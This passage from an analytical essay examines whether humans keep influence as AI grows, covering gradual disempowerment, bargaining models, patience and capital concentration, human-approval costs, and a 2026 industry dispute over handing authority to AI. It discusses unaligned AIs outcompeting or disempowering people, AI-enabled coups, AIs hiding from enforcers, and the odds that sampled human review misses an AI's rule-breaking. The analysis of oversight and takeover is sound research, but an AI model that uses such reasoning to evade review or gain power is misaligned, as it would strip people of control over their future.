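Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, answered in the comments that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objected that the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The commenter found a closer parallel in the aristocrats who read Voltaire and other critics of absolute rule, and sometimes came to agree with them. AI could win people over in the same way, but entertaining writing would be cheap, so people who favoured human control might keep up even if they funded only 1% of it.

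Kulveit also questioned whom the government's AIs would serve. If they obey the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. If they obey the state as an institution, there may be no person who can redirect them. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and adjust the AIs' goals. Officials could do that only if they kept the legal and practical means to change those goals.

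Leaders may also choose to give up control. Another co-author imagined a leader who thinks, "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and accepts that an AI will do as it pleases afterwards. Rivals may have to accept similar bargains to avoid falling behind. Good advice also doesn't help leaders who won't ask for it. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world before imposing price controls on Venezuela, but either didn't ask or didn't listen.

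Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of the case he was criticising. In it, people prefer AIs that flatter them, and companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths. Handing resources to AI becomes fashionable, and people treat warnings as attacks on their status. Duvenaud has also discussed why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular, in Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. A careful minority could still preserve its share by strategy stealing, but in Davidson's story it holds less than 1% of all wealth and would lose any vote on how to use the stars. Davidson found the story more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely.

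Strategy stealing therefore protects people who own AI and want to keep control of it. Under the assumption, they have a strategy as good as an unaligned AI's, but they may not use it.

### One delay or a permanent handicap

In another discussion of the paper, a commenter compared two AI companies. The people at one want only their AIs and those AIs' successors to have power, while the people at the other want to stay in charge themselves. If both can align AI, the second company should win almost half the time, because keeping its people alive and in charge takes few resources.

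If alignment is unsolved, the second company might work on it for a month and have a 50% chance of success. Suppose that before this delay, the company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. To win despite the delay, it would need to start more than one month ahead, which has a probability of one third. Its chance of winning with an aligned AI therefore falls from a half to a sixth.

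That is a serious loss, but it happens once. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that continue for as long as human involvement is expensive. The disagreement is largely about whether aligning AI sets people back only once, after which they can compete on equal terms. If so, the failure in this example is one of AI alignment, not of institutions that slowly stop serving people.

### Whether AIs would respect human property

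Matthew Barnett, a researcher, thinks people could keep their wealth even if AIs don't share their values. An AI that wants paperclips could take a job and buy them with its wages. Trying to seize power would be risky and wasteful, he argues, and stealing from humans would weaken the laws that AIs rely on to make long-term plans. AIs will also become obsolete as better ones appear, so they have a reason not to set a precedent for the strong robbing the weak. Humans could live off their savings, much as retired people do now.

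Guive Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that people should give AIs property rights so that AIs depend on the same legal system as humans. This would give even an unaligned AI a reason to behave well. But an AI that can keep upgrading itself has less reason to fear obsolescence, and AIs might find a way to protect one another's property without protecting humans'.

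Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines such hopes with a bargaining model. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI doesn't care about people. It will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

x < 1 − θ + γ

Here x is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before. The AI's independence, θ, is 0 if it can produce nothing without human help and 1 if it doesn't need people at all. The last term, γ, is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

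If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only 10% of those resources to match their old standard of living. An AI that would lose 20% of its output without human help might leave people that 10%. If it didn't need their help, it would leave them that share only if they could destroy more than 10% of what it could produce. As AI grows more capable, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

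Property law can strengthen people's position by deterring theft, but somebody has to enforce it. If AIs enforce the law after people have lost their bargaining power, the outcome depends on whether those AIs care about people or have built-in limits. Mohseni concludes that alignment then becomes necessary again. The model doesn't prove that AI will become independent of people, and if people keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do, the bargain could last.

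Even if people's property were secure, their share of wealth could shrink. If AIs are allowed to own what they earn, people could live comfortably for centuries while AIs came to own nearly everything else. Barnett's plan might therefore keep people safe and rich without preserving their share of influence.

### The cost of keeping people alive

People may be so cheap to support that even a slightly kind AI would do it. One commenter estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of GDP today. Another replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost closer to 100%. If output grew a hundredfold, those shares would fall to about 0.01% and 1%.

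The transition is harder because when the economy has only doubled, maintaining today's standard of living still takes half of its output. The second commenter compared a company that spends $10,000 a month on one person and five AI workers with one that spends the same amount on ten AI workers. If all workers are equally productive, the second company produces two thirds more and attracts the investors. People could still live on income from its shares, but only if they own some or the government taxes that income on their behalf.

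An indifferent AI also has no reason to support people, even if doing so takes few resources. Mohseni adds that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an AI with open-ended goals can use all three without limit. Competition among AIs makes this worse if those that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose that aligned AIs leave 10% of resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, the monitors must take more than 20% of the resources of each one they catch for aligned AIs to spread faster.

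### A large human share in very few hands

Humanity could keep its whole share while most people lose most of theirs. Suppose that wages make up 60% of all income and returns on property the other 40%. A household earns $50,000 in wages and $2,000 from savings. AI then triples total income, and all of it still goes to humans, but only to owners, in proportion to what they already had. Everybody's income from property is multiplied by 7.5, so the household receives $15,000 instead of $52,000, and its share of total income falls by about 90%. Someone who received $1 million a year from property now receives $7.5 million.

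Legal barriers could widen the gap. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Another replied that such rules restrict AIs at least as much as people, so they favour the few people who are allowed to invest. Davidson suggested giving everybody money from taxes on AI, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. People would then not need a new government payment every year, but they would still need the government to protect their investments.

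Leverage over AI may be just as concentrated. Mohseni shows that if AI can buy what it needs from several competing groups, those groups undercut each other until none of them gains from the trade. A group that controls something AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, keeps its bargaining power. Everyone else then depends on how that group chooses to treat them.

Governments that live mainly on oil revenue depend little on their citizens, so they can often ignore public opinion and buy the loyalty of powerful people. Political scientists call these rentier states. In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the risk that AI will have a similar effect "the intelligence curse". *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison and recommends that legislators tax AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman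 are fairly rich, and their citizens mostly lack political power rather than basic necessities. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income doesn't determine how it treats people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics. It proposes corporations through which AI agents could hold property, and considers the objection that these corporations would come to control much of the economy. It answers that people could tax them and would still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as governments respect election results. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will have less reason to do so once they no longer need voters' work, taxes or military service.

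Davidson is more worried about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately. AI that obeys a single person could replace the soldiers, police and officials who might inform on the plotters or refuse to help them. Aligning the AI with its user does not protect against this. Other people could match the group's strategy only if they had comparable AI and enough control over weapons and infrastructure to resist.

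Judging the strategy-stealing assumption for a particular world therefore means checking both humanity's total influence and how it is distributed among people. The assumption could hold for the hundred richest people, who have capable AI and something to invest, but mean almost nothing for someone who has neither.

### Signs that people are losing their hold

Labour's share of income is the most familiar measure of how far AI has replaced people. Kulveit and colleagues reported that in the United States it had stayed near 60% for over a century, so as of early 2025 automation had not visibly displaced human work in the economy as a whole. This is only mildly reassuring, because in a simplified model in the same paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. People may also lose work to others who use AI before they lose it to AI acting alone.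 *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI.

A falling labour share would show that AI depends less on people, but it would not show who has gained the influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose several other measures, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. The table lists some of these measures alongside other signs.

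| Sign | What would be worrying | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | A long fall from its usual level | The money may be going to human owners. |
| Ownership | Most people own too little to live on | Generous public payments may hide the problem for years. |
| The tax base | Governments rely on AI profits and hardly tax wages | Strong courts and elections may still protect citizens. |
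| Unsupervised spending | AI makes most large business decisions without approval | A well-aligned AI may be doing what its owners want. |
| Culture | AI produces most of what people read and watch | People may still choose what succeeds. |
| Law and security | Few people can follow the laws, and police forces need few human officers | Laws can be complicated for other reasons. |
| Reversibility | Attempts to overrule or replace AI fail | Nobody may have tried. |

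Delegating work to AI isn't in itself a loss of power, so the most direct test is whether people can reverse the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A government that uses AI to assess taxes could check this by returning one region to human assessors for a month. If the expense and disruption are bearable, it still has a choice. If it no longer has trained staff, can't read its own records without the AI, or can't overcome opposition from the companies that supply the AI, its legal right to switch back is of little use.

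## Choices people will not hand over to AI

If people keep a decision for themselves, they don't have to win it back later. But a rival AI doesn't need anyone's approval to act, so each choice people keep may reduce their influence. This is part of the eleventh failure on Christiano's list, that people want things other than long-run influence. He expects most of those wants to be compatible with gathering and defending resources, though he isn't confident of this.

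### Why some values resist delegation

Many people want to run their own lives even where a machine would choose better. They can let an AI earn money on their behalf because a dollar is worth the same whoever earned it. But if an AI picks the best career for its user and enrols them in the training, the user loses the chance to choose, even if they do well.

They may also want to understand what they approve. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see how it turns out, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears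 that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science.

People cannot delegate living among others to an AI, and contact with others leaves them open to persuasion. Many also want to be useful to others, but the writer Ruxandra Teslo finds hardly any satisfying account of how they could be once AI does the work (Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*).

Some people want to change slowly, so that they can notice mistakes before they become permanent. Carlsmith points out that an agent that doesn't care what its successors will value can skip the work of keeping their values stable. An agent that reflects less may also move faster, even if it makes mistakes by its own standards.

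Moral rules are different because an AI can follow them on a person's behalf, but it then has to turn down some methods that a rival would use. A rule against lying may be only a small disadvantage, because an honest AI can still argue well for true conclusions, and a party that keeps its word is easier to trade with. Rules against cruelty and exploitation could be a larger disadvantage. Free societies have competed well so far, but Carlsmith warns that a hundred years of history is a small sample of the possible political strategies.

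### A strategy that works by creating suffering

Dai suggested that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might be to run huge numbers of programs that suffer. Researchers call the mistreatment of simulated minds "mindcrime". Nobody knows whether programs can suffer, but if they can, and if pain makes them learn faster, an aligned AI could gain just as much influence by running the same programs. An equally good strategy would therefore exist, but a decent user would forbid it.

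Dai added that a rival might deliberately choose a cruel method to stop people from copying it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible. The rival would gain nothing from this if a harmless method worked equally well, because an aligned AI that makes its own plans would use the harmless one. The rule therefore puts people at a disadvantage only to the extent that the cruel method works better than the best decent alternative.

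For example, suppose cruelty raises a rival's growth from 25% to 30% a year. If people have no substitute and stay at 25%, a 99-to-1 lead disappears in about 117 years. If they find a harmless method that gives them 29% growth, the lead lasts almost 600 years. Research into harmless substitutes could therefore be very valuable.

But refusing to copy the method does not help its victims. A majority that cared about them would want to outlaw the method, and doing so would also remove the rival's advantage.

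### Putting a price on a value

Someone who wants to know how much influence a value costs could do the following:

1. Write the value as a rule that tells the AI what to provide, what to refuse or when to wait.
2. Compare the best strategy that obeys the rule with the best one that breaks it.
3. Ask whether a protected reserve could satisfy the value, leaving the AI free to compete with everything else. If so, the price is the size of the reserve.
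4. If the rule limits every competitive act, estimate the factors by which resources grow each year with the rule, h, and without it, a. A 99-to-1 lead then lasts ln 99 / ln(a/h) years.
5. Repeat the estimate for a world in which AI works faster.

People could set aside 1% of the world's resources at the start and spend what it produces on food every year. One commenter estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output. The reserve would not need to grow, because the same food would take a shrinking share of a growing economy. If output grows by 30% a year, that share falls to 0.1% after about nine years. If humans started with 99% of the world's resources, they would use the remaining 98% to compete, and their share of everything outside the reserve would settle at 98.99%.

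This assumes that the population and the real cost of food stay the same, and that nobody can seize the reserve. If AIs bid up the price of land, people would need to own farmland, not just have money to buy food.

A rule that a person must approve every important decision would reduce humans' share of resources much more. Suppose it cuts the growth of human resources from 30% to 28% a year, while an unaligned AI's resources still grow by 30%. Humans who start with 99% of the total would have 95% after a century and 82% after two, and the two sides would have equal resources after about 300 years.

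A short delay is enough to lose those two points. If each round of investment takes an AI 16 days and a person needs one more day to approve it, growth falls from 30% to 28% a year. If the AI becomes four times as fast, each round takes it four days, but the person still needs a day. The rival's resources then grow by 186% a year and the humans' by 132%, and the humans' lead lasts only 22 years. A human delay that hardly matters today could matter much more once everything around it has sped up.

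Most values have one part that a reserve can cover and another that it can't.

| Value | What a reserve could cover | What would slow competition |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for oneself | Private life and local government | Approving each business or military decision |
| Understanding before approving | Study that can wait | Refusing every plan that nobody can follow |
| Living among other people | Human teachers, priests and neighbours | Requiring human staff in companies that compete with AI |
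| Changing slowly | Communities that keep their old ways | Holding back improvements to the AI that competes |
| Refusing to lie, exploit or be cruel | Very little, since the rules apply everywhere | Turning down the most profitable method |

### Making approval cheaper

People can approve an AI's aims instead of each of its actions. An owner might tell an AI to expand a company within the law and keep the owner in control, then review the results once a year. This removes almost all the delay of waiting for human approval, and the owner still decides what the company is for. But it does little for someone who wants to understand each step, and it depends heavily on the AI interpreting the aim as the owner meant it.

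They can also review a sample. If a person checks one round of investment in ten and the others go ahead without waiting, the lead in the first example lasts about 2,800 years instead of 300. Sampling is good at catching repeated misconduct. If the AI breaks a rule 22 times and reviewers recognise every breach they see, they have a 90% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only half, it takes 45 breaches for the same chance. A single breach goes undetected at least nine times in ten, so people would have to review every decision they couldn't reverse and sample only the rest.

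An agreement that binds all competitors removes the disadvantage. If everybody accepts the approval rule, everybody grows by 28% and their shares do not change. A company that adopts such a rule alone bears the disadvantage alone. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two delays, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

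The six-week delay happens once, but the 14-day wait recurs with every model. If a new model arrived every six months and all work on its successor stopped during the wait, each cycle would take almost 8% longer. The actual slowdown is probably smaller, because other work can continue.

Even a perfect agreement would leave people tempted to delegate to AI. Christiano guessed in his interview that AI risk might still be a third as large without competition, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. An agreement also has no effect on an AI that hides from those who enforce it.

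### How much people delegate now

AI companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI. Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. A closer measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

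The 26% figure is a rough guide because it comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. The change over six months is still striking, and it occurred in work where mistakes could affect every later model. Neither figure measures how carefully people checked Claude's work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the evaluation group Apollo Research wants companies to report to government how much of this work they have automated.

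There is less evidence on the drawbacks of human review, but some on how well it works. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people followed bad advice more than twice as often when they never learned the correct answers. Requiring approval from someone who can't find out whether earlier approvals were mistakes may therefore add delay without much protection. Cyber defenders already accept this delay, although attackers don't have to.

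### The public dispute of November 2026

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). He urged his audience to reject the consensus. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, gives his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

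In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November), Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited past remarks in which Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

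Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. His view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was "mixed". He thought it clearly desirable in many cases, but accepted that society might need to limit AI that builds other AI and might have to slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing their jobs. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

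Other executives took similar-sounding positions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

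In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the 30 November post that proposed limits on AI capability, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They also wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right about this, alignment alone would not give people influence they could direct.

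Critics doubt that any of these positions will hold. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but thinks that the only stable alternative to a handover for any company is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs can monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them, which resembles strategy stealing. He expects this to fail on the current path, and does not know a good way to cap the speed of progress.

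Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but competition could gradually weaken it. A company that lets AI complete every task has nobody left who understands the business well enough to direct it. Amodei has said that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. This is a choice people would prefer to keep but might give up because a rival did.

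### A luxury, or what people are competing for

Teslo writes that in San Francisco, insisting on human flourishing seems "almost indulgent", because many people there put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not their preferred outcome, but was much better than everybody dying. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their aims, because those that do so succeed. Carlsmith compares this process to a demanding employer who allows workers only as much holiday as they need to keep working.

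Teslo replies that people who live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct may have kept very little of what they love about being human. This is a serious objection to winning no matter what people give up to do it. Influence is useful to people because it lets them pursue what they care about, and an AI that held 99% of it for people who never decided anything would be more their guardian than their agent.

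Still, the luxury view is right that a permanent handicap eventually leaves people with almost nothing to decide. How much this matters depends on how long the handicap lasts. If people keep the approval rule for a century and growth rates are equal afterwards, they end up with 95% of the future instead of 99%, so the rule is worthwhile if it makes their part at least 4% better. If they keep it for two centuries, it has to make their part about 21% better.

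People could also suspend some rules while competition is fierce and restore them later. This is reasonable for rules about routine purchases, as long as somebody keeps the skill and the legal power to take over again. It doesn't work for rules against cruelty, because restoring them later can't undo the suffering. If people can't keep every rule, they have the most reason to keep the ones that protect against irreversible harm.

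## Saving, spending and the slow loss of share

People also want to enjoy what they own, and they can't invest what they spend on food, travel or parties. An AI that cares only about the far future can invest everything. This difference is the rest of the eleventh failure on Christiano's list. Because of it, people could lose a little of their share once, or nearly all of it slowly.

Christiano had described the mechanism in the 2013 post *Why might the future be good?* He argued that long-run competition favours patience, not selfishness. Resources are useful for almost any long-term aim, so those who care most about the distant future will put the most into gathering them. For example, patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care what government looks like in a century will work on that instead of short-term political wins. People's wishes for their own near future would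 gradually lose influence.

Christiano suggested two reasons why history has not looked much like this. Animals, including humans, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, and people can't reliably pass on their values. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire staff, whose values slowly replace the founder's. Machines might remove both obstacles. One commenter doubted that machines with stable long-term goals would be efficient enough to survive competition from cruder designs. Christiano thought a rival that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won irreversibly, for instance by killing everyone else.

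Christiano considered this mostly good news because he thought people's wishes for the far future were mostly altruistic. It would be much worse if the most patient party were an unaligned AI.

### A tenth of wealth or a tenth of income

In his 2019 post, Christiano imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future, while humans use only a tenth of their 99% this way. The AI then has about 9% of the influence (1 / (1 + 9.9)).

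He called this a one-time advantage because he counted only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. On this view, someone who cares about both the present and the future is like two people, one who spends nine tenths of the money and one who invests the rest as patiently as any AI. Once the first has spent everything, only patient investors are left, and their shares stop changing.

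But this works only if people set a tenth aside and leave it alone. If they instead save a tenth of each year's income, and capital returns 20% a year, human wealth grows by 2% a year while the AI's grows by 20%. The 99-to-1 lead is then gone in 28 years.

Dai wasn't sure that the advantage would arise only once, and thought even a single loss could be serious. People might decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term, after an AI that respected their earlier wishes had helped them spend most of what they had. Christiano agreed that people might neglect the long-term future and that AI would give them new opportunities to do so.

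### Whether spending keeps up with wealth

Suppose that the AI never spends anything and both sides earn 20% a year. If humans start with 99 times the AI's wealth and spend 2% of their own every year, the two sides will be equal in about 230 years. The rate of return makes no difference, because it multiplies both fortunes equally.

If humans instead spend a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of their starting wealth, they can cover it with a reserve, as with food. At a 20% return, the reserve takes a tenth of their wealth. They give up that tenth only once, so their share settles at 98.9%.

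Most people would want something in between, with spending that rises as they get richer. If it starts at 2% of their wealth and grows by a rate g each year, while capital returns r, the fraction they have to set aside is

0.02 / (r − g)

With returns of 20%, spending that grows by 10% a year takes a fifth of humans' wealth, and spending that grows by 15% takes two fifths. Even then, humans end up with 98.3% of the total. At 18% growth, the formula gives 100%, so humans have nothing left to invest for the future and lose their lead, as in the first case. Christiano is therefore right about the one-time advantage as long as human spending grows at a rate clearly below the return on capital.

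When returns are low, people have to set aside much more of their wealth to pay for the fixed amount. At 4% a year they would need to set aside half of it, and at 2% all of it. If the AI is impatient too and spends 2% of its wealth each year, the ratio of human to AI wealth doesn't change.

### What economists have proved about patience

Economists usually describe a saver with two numbers. The rate of impatience, ρ, is how much less a person values the same enjoyment a year later. The other number, θ, measures reluctance to postpone spending: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by θ per cent. Someone who lives off investments with a steady return r will let their wealth and spending grow at the rate

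g = (r − ρ) / θ

and spend the remaining r − g of their wealth each year. In the table below, people have a rate of impatience of 2% and the AI invests everything.

| Return | θ | Growth of human wealth | Spending, as a share of wealth | Time until a 99-to-1 lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3% | 2% | 230 years |
| 5% | 2 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 131 years |
| 20% | 1 | 18% | 2% | 230 years |
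| 20% | 2 | 9% | 11% | 42 years |

When θ is 2, higher returns make people spend a larger part of their wealth, because they expect to be much richer soon and see little point in waiting. An AI-driven boom could therefore make them lose share faster, even if they stay just as patient.

Frank Ramsey guessed in 1928 that differences in patience would split society in two, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed this for an economy in a steady state, where the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

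This happens because each additional machine earns less than the last. The most patient household keeps saving until the return falls to the lowest rate it will accept. If an AI will accept 1% a year and people want 3%, the return settles at 1%, and people would rather sell their capital and spend the money. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that in a model where time runs continuously, the less patient households always run out of capital after a finite time. The result is weaker when time moves in steps, because those households keep running out of capital but can rebuild it in between.

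Becker's households can't borrow, which protects them. Truman Bewley found at about the same time that when households can borrow, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing, because they have already spent their future wages.

AI could change this model in two ways. First, people might not have wages to fall back on. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, has shown that full automation could raise or lower wages. They rise if abundant machines still make human work a little more productive, but can fall towards zero if investors move their capital from tools that help workers to robots that don't need them. Second, and more hopefully, returns may never fall very far if robots can build more robots. Impatient people could then grow richer forever while their share of the total shrinks towards nothing.

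### Patience against good judgement

Patience is not the only thing markets reward. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in an economy with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible event, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who survives. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006) combines the two in a survival index:

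s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the weight an investor gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's. The sum runs over the possible events, where p is an event's true probability and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero for an investor whose probabilities are exactly right. Any investor whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing.

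Suppose investors bet each year on an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Someone who puts the chance at 60% loses about 2% a year relative to someone who gets it right, about the same as if they had spent an extra 2% of their wealth. Humans who spend an extra 2% a year could therefore keep their share of wealth against an AI that makes errors of this size. But the strategy-stealing assumption compares AIs of equal ability, and if both sides forecast equally well, the side that spends more of its wealth each year loses share.

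Blume and Easley found that the conclusions of these theorems can fail when markets are incomplete, and nobody can yet buy insurance against most of what might happen in the far future. They also assumed an economy of limited size, and warned that the results may not hold if it grows too quickly. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy the survivor is the investor who is effectively less averse to risk. This fits the table above, because in standard models θ measures aversion to risk as well as reluctance to postpone spending. The finding also suggests that an AI's wealth could outgrow that of people who are just as patient but more cautious.

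### Capital after full automation

In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They began with the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so whenever the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Once machines can do all the work, additional machines stay useful without more workers, and this correction disappears.

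Trammell and Patel concluded that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to keep investing this way. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors in AI would control all the galaxies. Trammell and Patel had human dynasties in mind, but an unaligned AI could have all of these advantages except the initial wealth.

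They take the right amount of risk to be roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, this means staking 20% of one's wealth each time, and wealth then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Someone who stakes only 10% grows by about 1.5% per bet, and would lose a 99-to-1 lead over a Kelly investor after about 900 bets. Staking 40% is worse than not betting, because it shrinks wealth by about 0.2% per bet. An AI that takes far too much risk would therefore be less of a threat here than one that takes the right amount.

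Unequal returns would have the same effect as unequal saving. Large funds can afford better advice and can buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If an AI fund earned 20% a year and millions of small human savers earned 19%, the fund would overtake the savers' combined wealth after about 550 years, even if the savers spent nothing.

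Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, considers this an extreme case. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed what savers demand plus what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value every year and savers want 3%, each new machine must earn 33% a year, no matter how many machines already exist. Albrecht finds it easier to believe that capital's share of income rises to perhaps 60% or 70% and stops there.

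This is a good objection to the forecast that wages will shrink to nothing as a share of income, but it gives little reason to think impatient owners would keep their capital. In Albrecht's model, all savers are equally impatient. If some are more patient than others, growth stops when the return on capital has fallen to the lowest rate the most patient saver will accept, and the others lose their capital but keep their wages, as in Becker's economy.

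A co-author of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper objected in the comments that the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero, because fast technological change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will know sooner than people which kinds are about to become valuable. An aligned AI of equal ability would give its user the same information, so the danger is mainly to people without one. The commenter also objected that the essay treats people's preferences as fixed. If AI-made culture taught people to spend more, they could become less patient when patience mattered most.

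In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz complained that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. The main one here is that people still own the machines and courts still protect their property, which might not hold once people are no longer needed. Trammell returned to the subject in 2026 in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview that also covers whether autocracies could outgrow democracies and how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. An autocracy that forced its people to save would have the same advantage as a patient investor.

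### Taxing savers

Christiano suggested that a majority could tax savers to recover some of what it loses. In the example where humans spend 2% of their wealth a year and capital returns 20%, a 12% tax on the AI's income would slow the growth of its wealth to 17.6% a year, the same rate as the humans'. Humans could spend the revenue and still keep their lead.

The tax has to fall on capital, because an AI that never consumes would never pay a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to play the main role once taxing people's work no longer raises revenue, and capital taxes to take over in an economy centred on AI. Trammell and Patel added to their essay in January that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but it also wouldn't stop capital from becoming concentrated.

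Albrecht argues that savers can escape even a worldwide capital tax by saving less, which leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This is a serious problem if the savers are people who would rather spend their money when saving is taxed. An AI with no use for spending would probably keep saving regardless of the tax.

Moving money abroad is a better way to escape a tax. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor has to redirect new investment to the other country for about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the first. If it earns 100%, one year is enough. Governments can pressure tax havens now because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to its banks.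 But if growth depends on capital alone, a haven that attracts enough capital could outgrow the countries that want to punish it.

Governments could also require every owner to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must spend 5%. An AI that had to spend 5% on paperclips would fall behind humans who spend 2%. But the AI would have an incentive to report its research spending as consumption, so someone would have to check.

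Trammell and Patel point out that if policy keeps incomes fairly equal, the groups that have the most children will eventually hold most of the resources. If every AI also received an equal income, AIs would reach that position even sooner, because they can copy themselves much faster than people can raise families.

### Trusts and early agreements

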